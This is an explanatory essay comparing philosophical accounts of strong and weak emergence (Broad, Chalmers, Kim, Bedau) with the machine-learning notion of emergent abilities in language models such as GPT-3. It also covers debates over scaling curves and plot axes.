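# Strong and weak emergence and the predictability of sudden gains in AI capability

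## What does "emergence" mean in philosophy and in machine learning?

A system shows emergence when it has properties that its parts do not have by themselves. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) traces the term to George Henry Lewes in 1877. Philosophers still dispute how far such properties follow from facts about the parts. Since about 2020, researchers who build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have used the same word for abilities that larger models have and small ones lack. Philosophers and these researchers both call emergence "unpredictable", but they mean different things by the word.

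The standard philosophical example of emergence is the glider, a pattern in the Game of Life. The game, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, is a grid of square cells, each either live or dead. At every step a computer updates all the cells by one rule. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are, and all other cells die or stay dead. The rule contains nothing about movement, and no cell moves. Yet the glider, which has five live cells, reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps, and so travels across the grid.

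The machine-learning example is addition. In 2020 OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 in eight sizes and tested them on sums. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that the largest model correctly answered 80.2% of 2,000 random three-digit additions. The next largest answered less than 10% correctly. Nobody had programmed either model to add. Memorised answers cannot account for much of the score, because OpenAI searched the training text for the test problems and found only 17 of the 2,000. The model's mistakes also looked like errors in calculation, such as failing to carry a 1.

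### Strong and weak emergence

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks the word "emergence" covers two quite different concepts. In *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), he calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it are "not deducible even in principle from truths in the low-level domain", and weakly emergent when those truths are "unexpected given the principles governing the low-level domain".

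Gliders are weakly emergent and not strongly emergent. Someone who knew only the rule would hardly guess that gliders exist, but anyone with the rule and a starting pattern can work out every later step. It takes a fair amount of calculation, which is why the result was not obvious to begin with. Chalmers offers both sentences as first approximations, and they are different sorts of claim. Strong emergence concerns what the low-level facts imply, whoever is looking. Weak emergence, in his wording, depends partly on what people expect. (Other philosophers define it without reference to expectation, by how much computation a derivation needs.)

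Both concepts are much narrower than the loose idea of a whole with properties that its parts lack. In notes from 1990, Chalmers dismisses that idea as too common to be interesting, since filing cabinets and decks of cards would qualify. The physicist McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, instead defines emergence by this novelty and accepts that it occurs nearly everywhere. For example, the shininess of a piece of gold counts as emergent because a single gold atom isn't shiny.

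### The vocabulary of language models

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text and gives a probability for each possible next token. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and in GPT-3 it averages about 0.7 of a word. The function's adjustable numbers are called parameters. The smallest of the eight GPT-3 models has 125 million parameters and the largest has 175 billion.

The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them. A program runs the model on a passage, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text, which for each GPT-3 model was 300 billion tokens, or roughly 210 billion words. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses in an explainer that nobody enters a fact such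 as "apples grow on trees" by hand. Programmers write the learning procedure and find out what the model can do after it has been trained.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token. For the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, that comes to 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ operations.

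Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The usual penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The loss is the average penalty over a large body of text.

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates loss, or some other measure of performance, to model size, data or training compute. For loss the curve is usually a power law, L = aC⁻ᵇ, where C is training compute and a and b are fitted constants. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the loss by the same proportion, which would be about 11% if b were 0.05. Earlier work had found such a law, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that it held for two further orders of magnitude of compute with only small deviations.

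A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmark scores improve less regularly with model size than the loss does. OpenAI found fairly smooth improvement on most of its tests, but addition was an exception. As models grew, the loss fell smoothly, while the score on three-digit sums stayed near zero and then rose sharply.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such exceptions in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending a scaling law from the smaller models. On a graph, performance stays near random guessing up to some threshold of scale and then climbs well above chance.

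An ability can count as "present" here, and therefore as emergent, when a model is still too unreliable at it to be useful. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging in the GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters, although that model got more than nine out of ten three-digit sums wrong. A random guess at a three-digit sum is almost never right, so even a score of a few percent is well above chance.

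Wei and colleagues also say that the threshold is not a fixed property of the ability, and suggest that better training data could lower it. Results from later models support this. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports scores on simple addition of 100% for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, 99% for OLMo 2 with 7 billion and 98.5% for Gemma 2 with 9 billion, all without special training in arithmetic. The test problems were different from OpenAI's, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but all three models are smaller than the GPT-3 model that failed. The terms "smaller" and "larger" in this definition therefore make sense only within a family of models that developers trained in much the same way.

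### Two comparisons under one word

Philosophers compare a whole with its parts, while machine-learning researchers compare a large model with smaller ones. The difference is easy to miss because the two comparisons tend to go together in physics.

Wei and colleagues take their general idea of emergence from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, "More Is Different", by way of a blog post by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. Anderson argued that the behaviour of large aggregates of particles does not follow from "a simple extrapolation of the properties of a few particles". A few particles can be a small system or part of a large one. This distinction is unimportant for a drop of water but matters for language models, because the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 is not a component of the 175-billion-parameter one. OpenAI trained them separately, and the parts of the large model are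 its own parameters and the simple arithmetic units, or neurons, that they connect.

So "unpredictable" has two meanings. In philosophy, it means that nobody could deduce the property from facts about the parts, or at least that nobody would expect it from them. In machine learning, it means that nobody could extrapolate the ability from the performance of smaller models. Someone deducing a property has every detail of the system, while someone extrapolating an ability has only a few test scores from other systems, and the system in question may not exist yet.

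The two tests give different results for GPT-3. Anyone with the largest model's 175 billion parameters could in principle calculate its output for 556 plus 497 operation by operation, as a computer does when it runs the model. But someone with only the small models' scores would have had little reason to expect the jump to 80%. By contrast, researchers could extrapolate the loss along the power law with decent accuracy, but no one derived it from the values of individual parameters.

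An ability may also emerge in the part-whole sense without any jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) gives the example of a network that recognises cats. The ability belongs to the network as a whole, spread across its parameters, and not to any single neuron or layer. This would be true even if recognition had improved steadily as the network grew. CSET concludes that every ability of a neural network is emergent in this sense, since programmers design only the simple structure and the training procedure. This sense therefore does not distinguish surprising abilities from others.

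Some scientists want to keep the part-whole meaning of emergence but make it more demanding. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, hold that a system shows emergence only when a new and shorter description is enough to predict it, so that the underlying details can be ignored. For example, one can predict a fluid's flow from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, without tracking the position and momentum of every molecule. This standard does not require an abrupt change. To show emergence in a language model, a researcher would have to find the corresponding short description inside the network, and a steep curve on a benchmark would not be enough. Berti and colleagues adopt the same standard and consider an abrupt curve neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense. McKenzie is more cautious and holds that nobody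 has established whether discontinuity or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for the novelty that he thinks defines emergence.

These arguments are about the meaning of a word, and they don't change the GPT-3 scores. A forecaster who fails to predict an ability has the same problem whatever the ability is called. But the arguments do rule out inferring, just because a score jumped, that the ability is irreducible to the network's parts. People may make that inference because both fields use the word "emergence".

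### Other senses of "emergent"

Machine learning researchers use the term even more loosely. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, found at least four senses of "emergent properties" in research on language models. Two more appear above or in the survey by Berti and colleagues, and only one of the six requires suddenness.

| What "emergent" means | What is under comparison | Must the change be sudden? |
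|---|---|---|
| The model was not explicitly trained for it | The ability and the developers' aims | No |
| The model learned it from its pre-training data, the general text of its main training | The model before and after training | No |
| Smaller models lack it and larger ones have it (Wei and colleagues) | Small and large models | Not as worded |
| It appears sharply and at an unforeseeable size | Small and large models | Yes |
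| The model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, without further training | Tasks in training and tasks in the prompt | No |
| A new, shorter description of the network predicts it (Krakauer and colleagues) | The whole and its parts | No |

People confuse the third and fourth rows, partly because of Wei and colleagues' paper. As CSET points out, Wei and colleagues leave suddenness out of their one-sentence definition, although the rest of the paper makes clear that they do not count abilities that arrive gradually.

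Rogers and Luccioni criticize all four senses of "emergence" that they identify. What a model learned from its data could simply be called "learned". "Not explicitly trained for" might mean that the training text contained nothing relevant, but no outsider can check that for commercial models with undisclosed data. Even with open data, they argue, researchers have no good method for finding passages that resemble a test question without matching it exactly. OpenAI's search for its addition problems had this limitation, since it looked for the exact sums in two formats. The phrase might instead mean only that the developers did not know what was in the text, in which case "emergence" describes the developers' knowledge rather than the model.

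Critics of the sharp sense object that researchers have too few models to tell whether the rise is abrupt. OpenAI trained no models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the rise might well look smooth if some intermediate sizes were included. Wei accepts this possibility in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, but answers that performance would still be flat below some size and rise above it, and that extrapolating from the flat stretch would not have predicted the rise. He gives up the claim that the rise is abrupt but keeps the claim that extrapolation fails. That seems the right claim to keep, though it leaves open whether the flat stretch comes from the models or from the scoring, which gave no credit for a nearly correct sum.

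### How the axis changes the curve

Wei and colleagues plot scale on a logarithmic axis, and some critics think the jump comes from this choice of axis. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis stand for equal multiplications (1, 10, 100, 1,000), whereas on an ordinary (linear) axis they stand for equal additions (1, 2, 3, 4).

Suppose models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters score 0.5%, 5% and 50%. Each extra billion parameters adds half a percentage point, so the scores lie on a straight line when the parameter axis is linear. On a logarithmic axis, the three models are equally spaced, but the score rises by 4.5 points from the first to the second and by 45 points from the second to the third, so the line bends sharply upward.

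The shape of GPT-3's score curve also depends on whether the axis for model size is linear or logarithmic. Krakauer and colleagues give scores of about 1% for the model with 6.7 billion parameters, 8% for 13 billion and 80% for 175 billion. On a linear axis the curve gets flatter, because the score rises by 1.1 points per billion parameters between the first two models and by only 0.4 between the last two. On a logarithmic axis it gets steeper, because the score rises by about 24 points per tenfold increase in size between the first two models and by about 64 between the last two.

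Wei has replied to the charge by redrawing the arithmetic results on a linear axis, where a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters is still visible, though harder to read. He also defends the logarithmic axis as the natural one because developers scale models by multiplication, as Google did with PaLM, which came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. This is a fair defence, since a linear axis running to 175 billion crowds the six smallest GPT-3 models into the leftmost 4% of the graph and makes the flat stretch hard to see. But the choice of axis affects what counts as a sudden gain, meaning a large rise in measured performance over a small change in scale, training time or calendar time. Going from 13 to 175 billion parameters is a single step on OpenAI's list of models, but it is a thirteenfold increase in size and training compute.

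## What would make a property strongly emergent?

Chalmers's test for strong emergence, that nobody could deduce the property even in principle, comes from an old dispute about living things. Mechanists held that the physics and chemistry of a body's components explain everything the body does. Vitalists held that living bodies contain an extra component, an "entelechy", which inorganic matter lacks. The British philosopher C. D. Broad thought both sides had missed a third possibility, that a living body might contain only ordinary chemicals and still behave in ways that no study of those chemicals outside living bodies would reveal.

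### Broad's criterion

Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, considers a whole, R(A, B, C), formed by parts A, B and C standing in a relation R. He calls the whole's characteristic properties emergent if nobody could deduce them, "even in theory", from complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes with a different structure.

A clock has no emergent properties in this sense. Someone who has never seen one can work out what it will do from a description of its construction, because springs and wheels obey general laws that anyone can learn from other machines. Broad wrote in 1925 that silver chloride seemed different. As far as anyone knew, a chemist could study pure silver, pure chlorine and any number of their other compounds and still be unable to predict the properties of silver chloride without examining a sample. He did not claim that this had been proven.

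Deduction can fail like this because predicting how a whole will behave always requires knowing both how the parts behave separately and how their separate behaviours combine. People tend to forget the second requirement. Even if we know how much water each of two taps delivers per minute on its own, we can't simply add the amounts, because the taps may share a pipe and run more slowly when both are open. Physicists combine forces by adding them as vectors, and they have checked this rule on so many systems that they trust it for new ones. Chemists in Broad's day had no such rule for compounds.

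Broad thought that the parts of a whole determine its emergent properties, even though nobody could deduce those properties from the parts. He says that the properties of silver and chlorine completely determine those of silver chloride, in the sense that whenever the two elements combine in the right proportions and structure, the result has those properties, and nothing else has them. A separate law, which Broad calls "unique and ultimate", connects the properties of the parts to those of the whole. It is neither an instance of a general law about compounds nor the result of combining a law about silver compounds with a law about chlorine compounds.

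Broad calls laws of this kind trans-ordinal. He pictures matter as a hierarchy of orders, with things in each order made of things from the order below, as living bodies are made of chemical compounds. An intra-ordinal law connects properties within one order, whereas a trans-ordinal law connects two adjacent orders by stating, as a brute fact, that components of a certain kind in a certain arrangement have a certain property. If such laws exist, chemistry and biology are not just physics applied to complicated cases.

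Broad's chemical example failed within a few years, when quantum mechanics explained chemical bonding, and molecular biology later ended similar claims about life, as Elly Vintiadis recounts in *Emergence* (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Broad had allowed for this possibility, because he thought only evidence could show whether a trans-ordinal law was really ultimate. He made an exception for what he called trans-physical laws, which connect matter with colours, smells and other sensory qualities. He thought these would stay irreducible whatever chemists found.

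### A test of knowledge for a fact about the world

Broad defined emergence in terms of what cannot be deduced. Deducing is something people do, and some do it better than others, but he wanted the emergence of silver chloride's properties to be a fact about the compound that doesn't depend on chemists' abilities. In *Supervenient and Yet Not Deducible*, Kim (2009) asks whether emergence defined this way can be such a fact, and concludes that Broad's concept may be incoherent.

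Kim argues that if "not deducible" means that humans cannot do the deduction, then emergence depends on human limits. Broad avoids this by imagining a reasoner with unlimited mathematical powers. But such a reasoner can deduce a conclusion from premises exactly when they logically entail it, so for Kim "not deducible" now means "not entailed". Broad's position then becomes that the facts about the parts determine the emergent property without entailing it, which looks to Kim very much like a contradiction.

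No consistent formal system proves all the truths of arithmetic, but Kim argues that this isn't why emergentists hold that emergent properties can't be deduced. Even with every mathematical truth added to the premises, they would still say that the emergent property does not follow.

A better solution is to distinguish two strengths of determination. Philosophers say that higher-level properties supervene on lower-level ones when the higher-level properties cannot differ unless the lower-level ones do. Supervenience is metaphysical if this holds in every possible world, whatever its laws of nature, and nomological if it holds only in worlds that share our laws. Gliders supervene metaphysically on cells. If two grids match cell for cell at every step, then a glider crosses both or neither, regardless of the laws of nature.

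Chalmers holds that a strongly emergent property supervenes only nomologically. Under our laws of nature, anything with exactly your brain state would have your experiences, but he thinks the same brain could have no experiences under different laws. This resolves the contradiction, because on his account the physical facts entail the emergent property only in combination with a further fundamental law that doesn't follow from physics.

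Kim considers this response and denies that Broad can use it. He reads Broad as saying that the parts and *their own* laws are enough to fix the emergent property. If so, Broad cannot consistently include trans-ordinal laws in the base when he discusses determination but exclude them when he discusses deduction. That rule is fair, but it is doubtful that Broad breaks it. By "completely determined" he means only that the emergent property is present whenever its base is, and he immediately attributes this regularity to a separate, ultimate law. Chalmers reads Broad as holding a view close to Chalmers's own. Even if Kim is right about Broad, his objection does not apply to anyone who explicitly says that the extra laws are needed.

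### New causal powers

Defining strong emergence by supervenience raises two problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* points out that the definition works only if the laws of nature could have been different. Some philosophers deny this because they think a thing's powers belong to its essence, so that nothing could be an electron and behave differently. If they are right, whatever supervenes by law supervenes in every possible world, and the definition would miss strong emergence even where it existed. The second problem comes from G. E. Moore's ethics. He held that goodness is not a natural property and yet supervenes on natural properties with metaphysical necessity, so the definition would not count goodness as strongly emergent.

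Macdonald and Macdonald (2010), in *Emergence and Downward Causation*, ask what it is about a property that would make truths about it impossible to deduce from physics. They think that leaving this as a brute fact "invites mystery where there should be none". Like many others, they look for the answer in what emergent properties can cause.

Strong emergence requires more than a whole having a property that its parts lack. Crane (2001) observes in *The significance of emergence* that even the most extreme reductionist accepts such properties. Strong emergence also requires more than the whole doing something that no part can do alone. Ten one-kilogram weights together can tip a scale that one of them can't, but anyone can work this out by adding up the weights.

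So the power has to be new in a more demanding sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Timothy O'Connor and Hong Yu Wong require a fundamentally new power, one that does not result from any general way of summing the powers of the parts in their arrangement. They also hold that the organised parts *cause* the emergent property over time, much as one event causes a later one, whereas Broad thought the parts and the property were simultaneous.

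Jessica Wilson's version is perhaps the easiest to apply, because it compares what a feature can do with what its underlying state can do. When a person is thirsty, for example, a particular brain state underlies the thirst. That brain state can do everything the thirst can do, such as making the person reach for a glass, as well as things that depend on its fine detail, such as producing one exact reading on a scanner. The powers of the thirst are therefore a proper subset of the powers of the brain state, and Wilson calls such a feature weakly emergent. It keeps some independence, since the person would still have reached for the glass if her brain state had been slightly different. A strongly emergent feature would have at least one power that its underlying state lacks.

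The two definitions disagree about some cases. Suppose the felt quality of seeing red arises from the brain by a law of its own but is epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effects. It supervenes only nomologically, so Chalmers would count it as strongly emergent. O'Connor's definition excludes it because it has no new powers.

There are disagreements in the other direction too. If the laws of nature could not have been different, a new force that appeared only in large molecules would have new powers and would still supervene with metaphysical necessity. And if the causes in O'Connor and Wong's account only make their effects probable, the same arrangement of parts might produce the emergent property only some of the time. The property would then have new powers without supervenience of any kind. Kim thinks it unwise for an emergentist to go this far. If a property appears at random when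 its supposed base is present, it is hard to see in what sense it emerges from that base.

### Downward causation

If a whole has a power that its parts lack, that power would presumably affect the parts. When a property of a whole causes changes in its parts, this is called downward causation.

Some cases that sound like downward causation don't require strong emergence. A flock's shape affects where each bird flies, but as Vintiadis says, this is nothing more than the birds' combined effect on one another. Someone who knew how each bird responds to its neighbours could explain the birds' flight without referring to the flock.

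For a case that is not harmless, imagine the Game of Life with one exception to its usual rule: whenever live cells fill a ten-by-ten square, all hundred survive the next step. Most of them would normally die, because a live cell with more than three live neighbours dies. Now a live cell with eight live neighbours survives if it is in such a square and otherwise dies, so its fate no longer depends only on its own state and the states of its neighbours. Someone who had studied only small patterns would have no reason to expect the exception.

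Philosophers, following Brian McLaughlin, call the addition a configurational law, under which certain consequences follow when a certain large-scale arrangement occurs. Chalmers sees nothing incoherent in such laws. If our world has any, its ordinary low-level laws don't fully account for even the behaviour of particles. One could add a clause for the special arrangement to the low-level laws, just as one could write a longer rule for cells that mentions ten-by-ten squares. Chalmers thinks this only changes the wording, because the low-level laws without such clauses would still be incomplete.

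Chalmers considers this sort of emergence weaker than the sort he attributes to consciousness. Anyone with a complete record of every cell at every step could see that the block survives. Its survival would surprise only someone working from the starting pattern and the usual rule. According to Chalmers, even with a full list of where every particle ever goes, you could not deduce whether anybody feels anything.

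Philosophers disagree about whether strong emergence requires downward causation. Chalmers does not require it. Kim advises leaving it out of the definition, because it is so controversial that including it would make real examples harder to defend. But he also thinks emergentists should want it. In a passage that Macdonald and Macdonald quote, he says emergent properties "must do some serious causal work", but he then argues that there is no causal work left for them to do.

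### Kim's exclusion argument

The argument starts from five claims, each of which many philosophers find attractive. This version follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which adapts it from Wilson. Let E be an emergent property, such as being thirsty, and let P be the brain state it depends on.

1. **Dependence.** E never occurs without some lower-level base, and when the base P occurs, the laws of nature guarantee that E occurs at the same time.
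2. **Reality.** E is real.
3. **Efficacy.** E causes things.
4. **Distinctness.** E is not identical with P.
5. **Causal closure.** Every lower-level physical effect has a sufficient cause that is also physical and at the lowest level.

Suppose that E causes another emergent property, E*, as when the thirst causes a decision to get up and drink. By premise 1, E* has a base, a later brain state P*. By premise 5, P* has a lower-level physical cause, and the obvious candidate is P. If P brings about P*, and P* guarantees E*, then P also brings about E*. E* therefore has two causes, E and P, which are real and distinct by premises 2 and 4.

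The result is the same if E acts downward and causes P* directly. P* still has a physical cause by premise 5, again presumably P, so P* has two causes.

An effect with two separate sufficient causes is overdetermined, as when two stones hit a window at the same instant and either alone would have broken it. This can happen occasionally, but Kim finds it incredible that it would happen every time someone acts on a thought. If it doesn't, P is the cause and excludes E, which gives the argument its name. At least one item in the list has to be rejected, and different schools reject different ones.

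| Position | Premise it rejects | What it says about thirst |
|---|---|---|
| Reductionism (Kim's own conclusion) | 4, Distinctness | Thirst is the brain state, so there is only one cause |
| Eliminativism | 2, Reality | There is no such property |
| Epiphenomenalism | 3, Efficacy | Thirst is real but causes nothing |
| Weak emergentism | None | Thirst and brain state both cause the drinking, and do not compete |
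| Strong emergentism | Usually 5, Closure; sometimes 1, Dependence | Thirst makes a physical difference that the brain state's lower-level powers do not |

Weak emergentists accept all five premises but reject the comparison with the two stones. On Wilson's account, the thirst's power to move the arm is one of the powers of the brain state. When the person reaches for the glass, that single power operates once, so the thirst and the brain state are not independent causes as the two stones are.

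Macdonald and Macdonald keep closure in another way. They hold that the thirst and the brain state are a single event, and so a single cause, which is an instance of both a mental property and a physical property. They think that whether the mental property helps to *explain* the effect is a separate question, which people mistakenly confuse with the question of what caused it. They call their position strong emergence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists their earlier work along these lines under weak emergence, and Vintiadis doubts that their solution would satisfy someone who wants robust downward causation.

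Most strong emergentists answer Kim's argument by rejecting closure, which commits them to the view that some physical events, probably in brains, happen differently than they would under lower-level physics alone. Defenders of closure point to the enormous success of physics and biology over the last century. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright answers that physicists established their fundamental laws in small, carefully shielded systems, which gives little reason to think that those laws alone govern everything else.

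Crane thinks the argument is at least as awkward for non-reductive physicalism, a popular middle position. Its supporters say that mental properties are distinct from physical ones, as emergentists do, but they also want to keep closure, as reductionists do. On his account, they are emergentists without acknowledging it, and they also face the problem of mental causation.

### Incoherence, collapse and lack of evidence

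Strong emergence faces another charge of incoherence besides Kim's against Broad. Some philosophers think that being fundamental means depending on nothing, so a property cannot coherently be both dependent and fundamental. The usual reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to separate two meanings of "fundamental". In the first, something is fundamental if it is a building block of the world, found everywhere and dependent on no arrangement of other things. In the second, a property is fundamental if nothing else constitutes it. A strongly emergent property would be fundamental only in the second sense, because it appears only when other things stand in the right arrangement.

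Even if strong emergence is coherent, it may seem odd for a new property to appear at some arbitrary level of complexity. This leads some philosophers to panpsychism, the view that even the most basic matter has a trace of experience, so that experience never has to arise from matter that has none. Emergentists reply that physicists have added fundamental laws before, when the known ones could not account for electromagnetism or the weak nuclear force. O'Connor and Wong instead suppose that particles have always had a disposition to produce the new property together, and that only certain structures trigger it.

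That answer invites the collapse objection. If particles have always had the disposition to produce the new property, it is hard to see what is new. In the altered Game of Life, one could say that every cell always had the power to survive inside a ten-by-ten square but had never been in one. The same argument seems to apply to any supposedly new power of a whole, which would leave nothing that counts as strongly emergent.

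Some emergentists reply that being able to produce something with a power is different from having that power, just as being able to build an aeroplane does not make a person able to fly. Others reply that an account in terms of the parts alone would be a long, untidy list of exceptions, while a few properties of the whole would explain the same behaviour in a unified way. Still others accept the objection and change the theory. Sydney Shoemaker, for example, held that the parts have "micro-latent" powers, which appear only when the parts form the right kind of whole.

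Broad anticipated this objection in 1925. He thought it "matters little" whether one credits silver with countless latent properties or says that no general law of combination exists. He was surely right about prediction, since a chemist who had never seen silver chloride would be equally unable to predict its properties either way. But the objection threatens the claim that the new power belongs to the whole and not to the parts. Definitions of strong emergence based on new powers need that claim, while Chalmers's definition does not.

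McLaughlin grants that strong emergence is coherent and consistent with physics. The basic equations of physics take forces or energies as inputs, and they are compatible with a force that appears only in special configurations. But he objects that nobody has found such a force. If complex structures had fundamental powers of their own, physicists would expect to find signs of an unknown interaction in them, much as they found signs of the weak nuclear interaction. McLaughlin says there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for anything like this, and Mark Bedau, who defends weak emergence, agrees.

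Some philosophers of chemistry think the evidence is less one-sided. Acetone and propionaldehyde contain the same atoms in the same numbers, yet have different structures and behave differently. Robin Hendry argues from pairs like this that the quantum description of a molecule's constituents may fail to determine its structure. Eric Scerri objects that Hendry leaves out the molecule's surroundings, which may determine the structure. The dispute is still open, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It is evidence of a gap in the derivation of molecular structure from quantum mechanics, but not of a new force.

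Quantum entanglement is another popular example. After two particles interact, measurements on them can agree in ways that no description of each particle separately would predict. This shows that the separate states of the parts need not fix the state of the whole. But each particle already had the correlated property, such as spin, so no new kind of property or power has appeared.

McLaughlin's complaint does not apply to epiphenomenalists, who hold that conscious qualities have no effects, because such qualities would leave no trace for a physicist to find. But their view has a worse problem, because if the felt redness of red causes nothing, it does not cause people to believe that they experience it or to write about it.

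### Consciousness and quantum measurement

Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. By consciousness he means that there is something it feels like to be a certain system. He gives two reasons. First, a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains could not work out from them what it is like to see red. Second, a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness seems to involve no contradiction. If he is right on both counts, the physical facts do not entail the facts about consciousness. Since brain states and experiences still go together reliably, he concludes that fundamental psychophysical laws must connect them. These laws closely resemble Broad's trans-physical laws.

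Both reasons depend on what a perfect reasoner could deduce or coherently suppose, and physicalists challenge them on that point. Some argue that the features of experience that seem to resist physical explanation are illusions, which any finite mind might be prone to, and that there is therefore less to deduce than Chalmers believes.

Chalmers does not extend the argument to chemistry, biology or economics. He thinks that a being with unlimited powers of calculation who knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce everything else. Even if the laws of chemistry do not follow from the laws of physics, the being could work out where every molecule is from a complete record of where every atom is. On this view, any strong emergence in economics would come from the consciousness of the people who buy and sell.

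Macdonald and Macdonald doubt that the list is so short. They say the being could not deduce the price of coffee without knowing what people believe and want, and it is unclear whether "all the facts about consciousness" includes this. They also mention moral truths. Many philosophers hold that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Anyone who accepts this and believes there are moral truths seems committed to a second strongly emergent domain under Chalmers's definition.

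Chalmers considers quantum measurement the most likely place to find downward causation. Physicists describe a quantum system by a wavefunction, which normally changes smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation. "Collapse" interpretations of quantum mechanics add a second rule, that the wavefunction jumps when a measurement takes place. No one knows exactly what counts as a measurement. If a measurement requires some large-scale arrangement, as seems likely, then the second rule is a configurational law, and the arrangement of the whole changes how its parts behave.

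Chalmers doesn't call this a clear case, because it depends on which interpretation is correct, and interpretations without collapse have no second rule. It would also be a different type of emergence from consciousness, since measurement would involve new behaviour without any new quality, whereas consciousness would be a new quality that may or may not have effects. Some physicists and philosophers have proposed that consciousness makes the wavefunction collapse. If so, consciousness would have physical effects, and it would count as strongly emergent on the new-powers definition as well as on Chalmers's. He regards the question as wide open.

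## What is weak emergence, and does it rule out prediction?

Weakly emergent properties, unlike strongly emergent ones, follow from facts about the parts, but philosophers disagree about what else the term requires. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), Mark Bedau requires that the property be derivable only by computing what the parts do, step by step. Chalmers requires that the property be unexpected. Neither condition makes prediction impossible, although Bedau's rules out predicting the property by a shorter derivation.

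### Nominal, weak and strong

In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (2002), Bedau begins with the common expectation that anything emergent depends on its parts and is also somehow autonomous from them. He then distinguishes three kinds of emergence, which combine dependence and autonomy in different ways.

A property is nominally emergent if it belongs to a whole and is of a kind that the parts cannot have. Chalmers dismisses this loose idea, and Bedau agrees that it covers too much. Being a circle is nominally emergent because a circle consists of points, which have no shape. Yet anyone who knows that all the points lie at the same distance from a centre can tell immediately that they form a circle. Philosophers traditionally call properties that follow this easily "resultant".

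For Bedau, a strongly emergent property is a nominally emergent one that supervenes on the parts and has causal powers that do not come from theirs. Weak emergence lies between nominal and strong emergence, because a weakly emergent property's powers come from the parts, but through so many interactions that there is no simple explanation of how. On Bedau's definitions, no property can be both weakly and strongly emergent. Chalmers, however, thinks that strongly emergent properties will probably be weakly emergent too, because a property that nobody can deduce is usually one that nobody expected.

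### Derivation by simulation

Bedau calls a nominally emergent property weakly emergent if and only if someone could derive it from all the micro facts, "but only by simulation". The micro facts are the state and position of every part and the rule by which each part changes in response to its neighbours. They also include anything that enters or leaves the system and the outcome of any chance events.

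To derive a property by simulation, one applies the rule to every part to get the system's next state, and repeats this until the property appears. The alternative is a shortcut, such as a formula that gives a later state directly. For example, a stone that falls freely for t seconds covers about 4.9t² metres, so one can calculate that it falls about 490 metres in ten seconds without working out where it was at any earlier time. Looking further ahead takes no more work with such a formula, whereas the work of a simulation grows roughly in proportion to how far ahead one looks.

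People would need simulations even if they were fast and made no mistakes. To show this, Bedau imagines a supercalculator that never errs and works many orders of magnitude faster than any human. Its answers might look instantaneous to us, but it would still go through every step. If no shorter derivation exists, calculating faster does not create one, just as no mathematician, however quick, can find a largest prime number.

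Bedau's claim is therefore about which derivations exist, not which ones people have found. If someone discovered a shortcut for deriving a property, that would show the property had never been weakly emergent.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if no computation essentially simpler than the system's own process can determine its behaviour. Bedau treats this as the same idea as weak emergence. The idea applies to natural systems as well as computer models, because each state of a natural system also arises from local interactions in the previous state. Bedau says natural systems "simulate" themselves in a trivial sense.

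Bedau accepts that weakly emergent properties are predictable in principle, because anyone with the micro facts can run the simulation and see what happens. In Broad's account, by contrast, even someone who knows everything about the parts can't predict emergent properties. Running a simulation seems to count as prediction when it runs faster than the process itself, though some philosophers object that watching a process unfold is not predicting it. Weather forecasters, for example, make predictions by simulating the atmosphere. But forecasting an open system also requires knowing every outside influence before it arrives, and Bedau admits that people can have such knowledge only "in principle".

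### A blinker and an R pentomino

Some patterns in the Game of Life have shortcuts, while others apparently have none. Live cells survive with two or three live neighbours, and dead cells become live with exactly three.

Three live cells form a vertical strip, and every other cell is dead. We find the next state by counting the live neighbours of each cell in and around the strip. The bold numbers are the counts for the three live cells.

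| Row | Cell to the left | Cell in the strip's column | Cell to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the strip | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top of the strip | 2 | **1** | 2 |
| Middle of the strip | 3 | **2** | 3 |
| Bottom of the strip | 2 | **1** | 2 |
| Below the strip | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top and bottom cells die because each has only one live neighbour. The middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells to its left and right have three each and become live. No other dead cell has exactly three, so the result is a horizontal strip of three cells. In the next step, the same rules restore the vertical strip. Players call this pattern a blinker. There is an obvious shortcut for predicting its state. The strip is vertical after any even number of steps and horizontal after any odd number, so it is vertical after a million steps.

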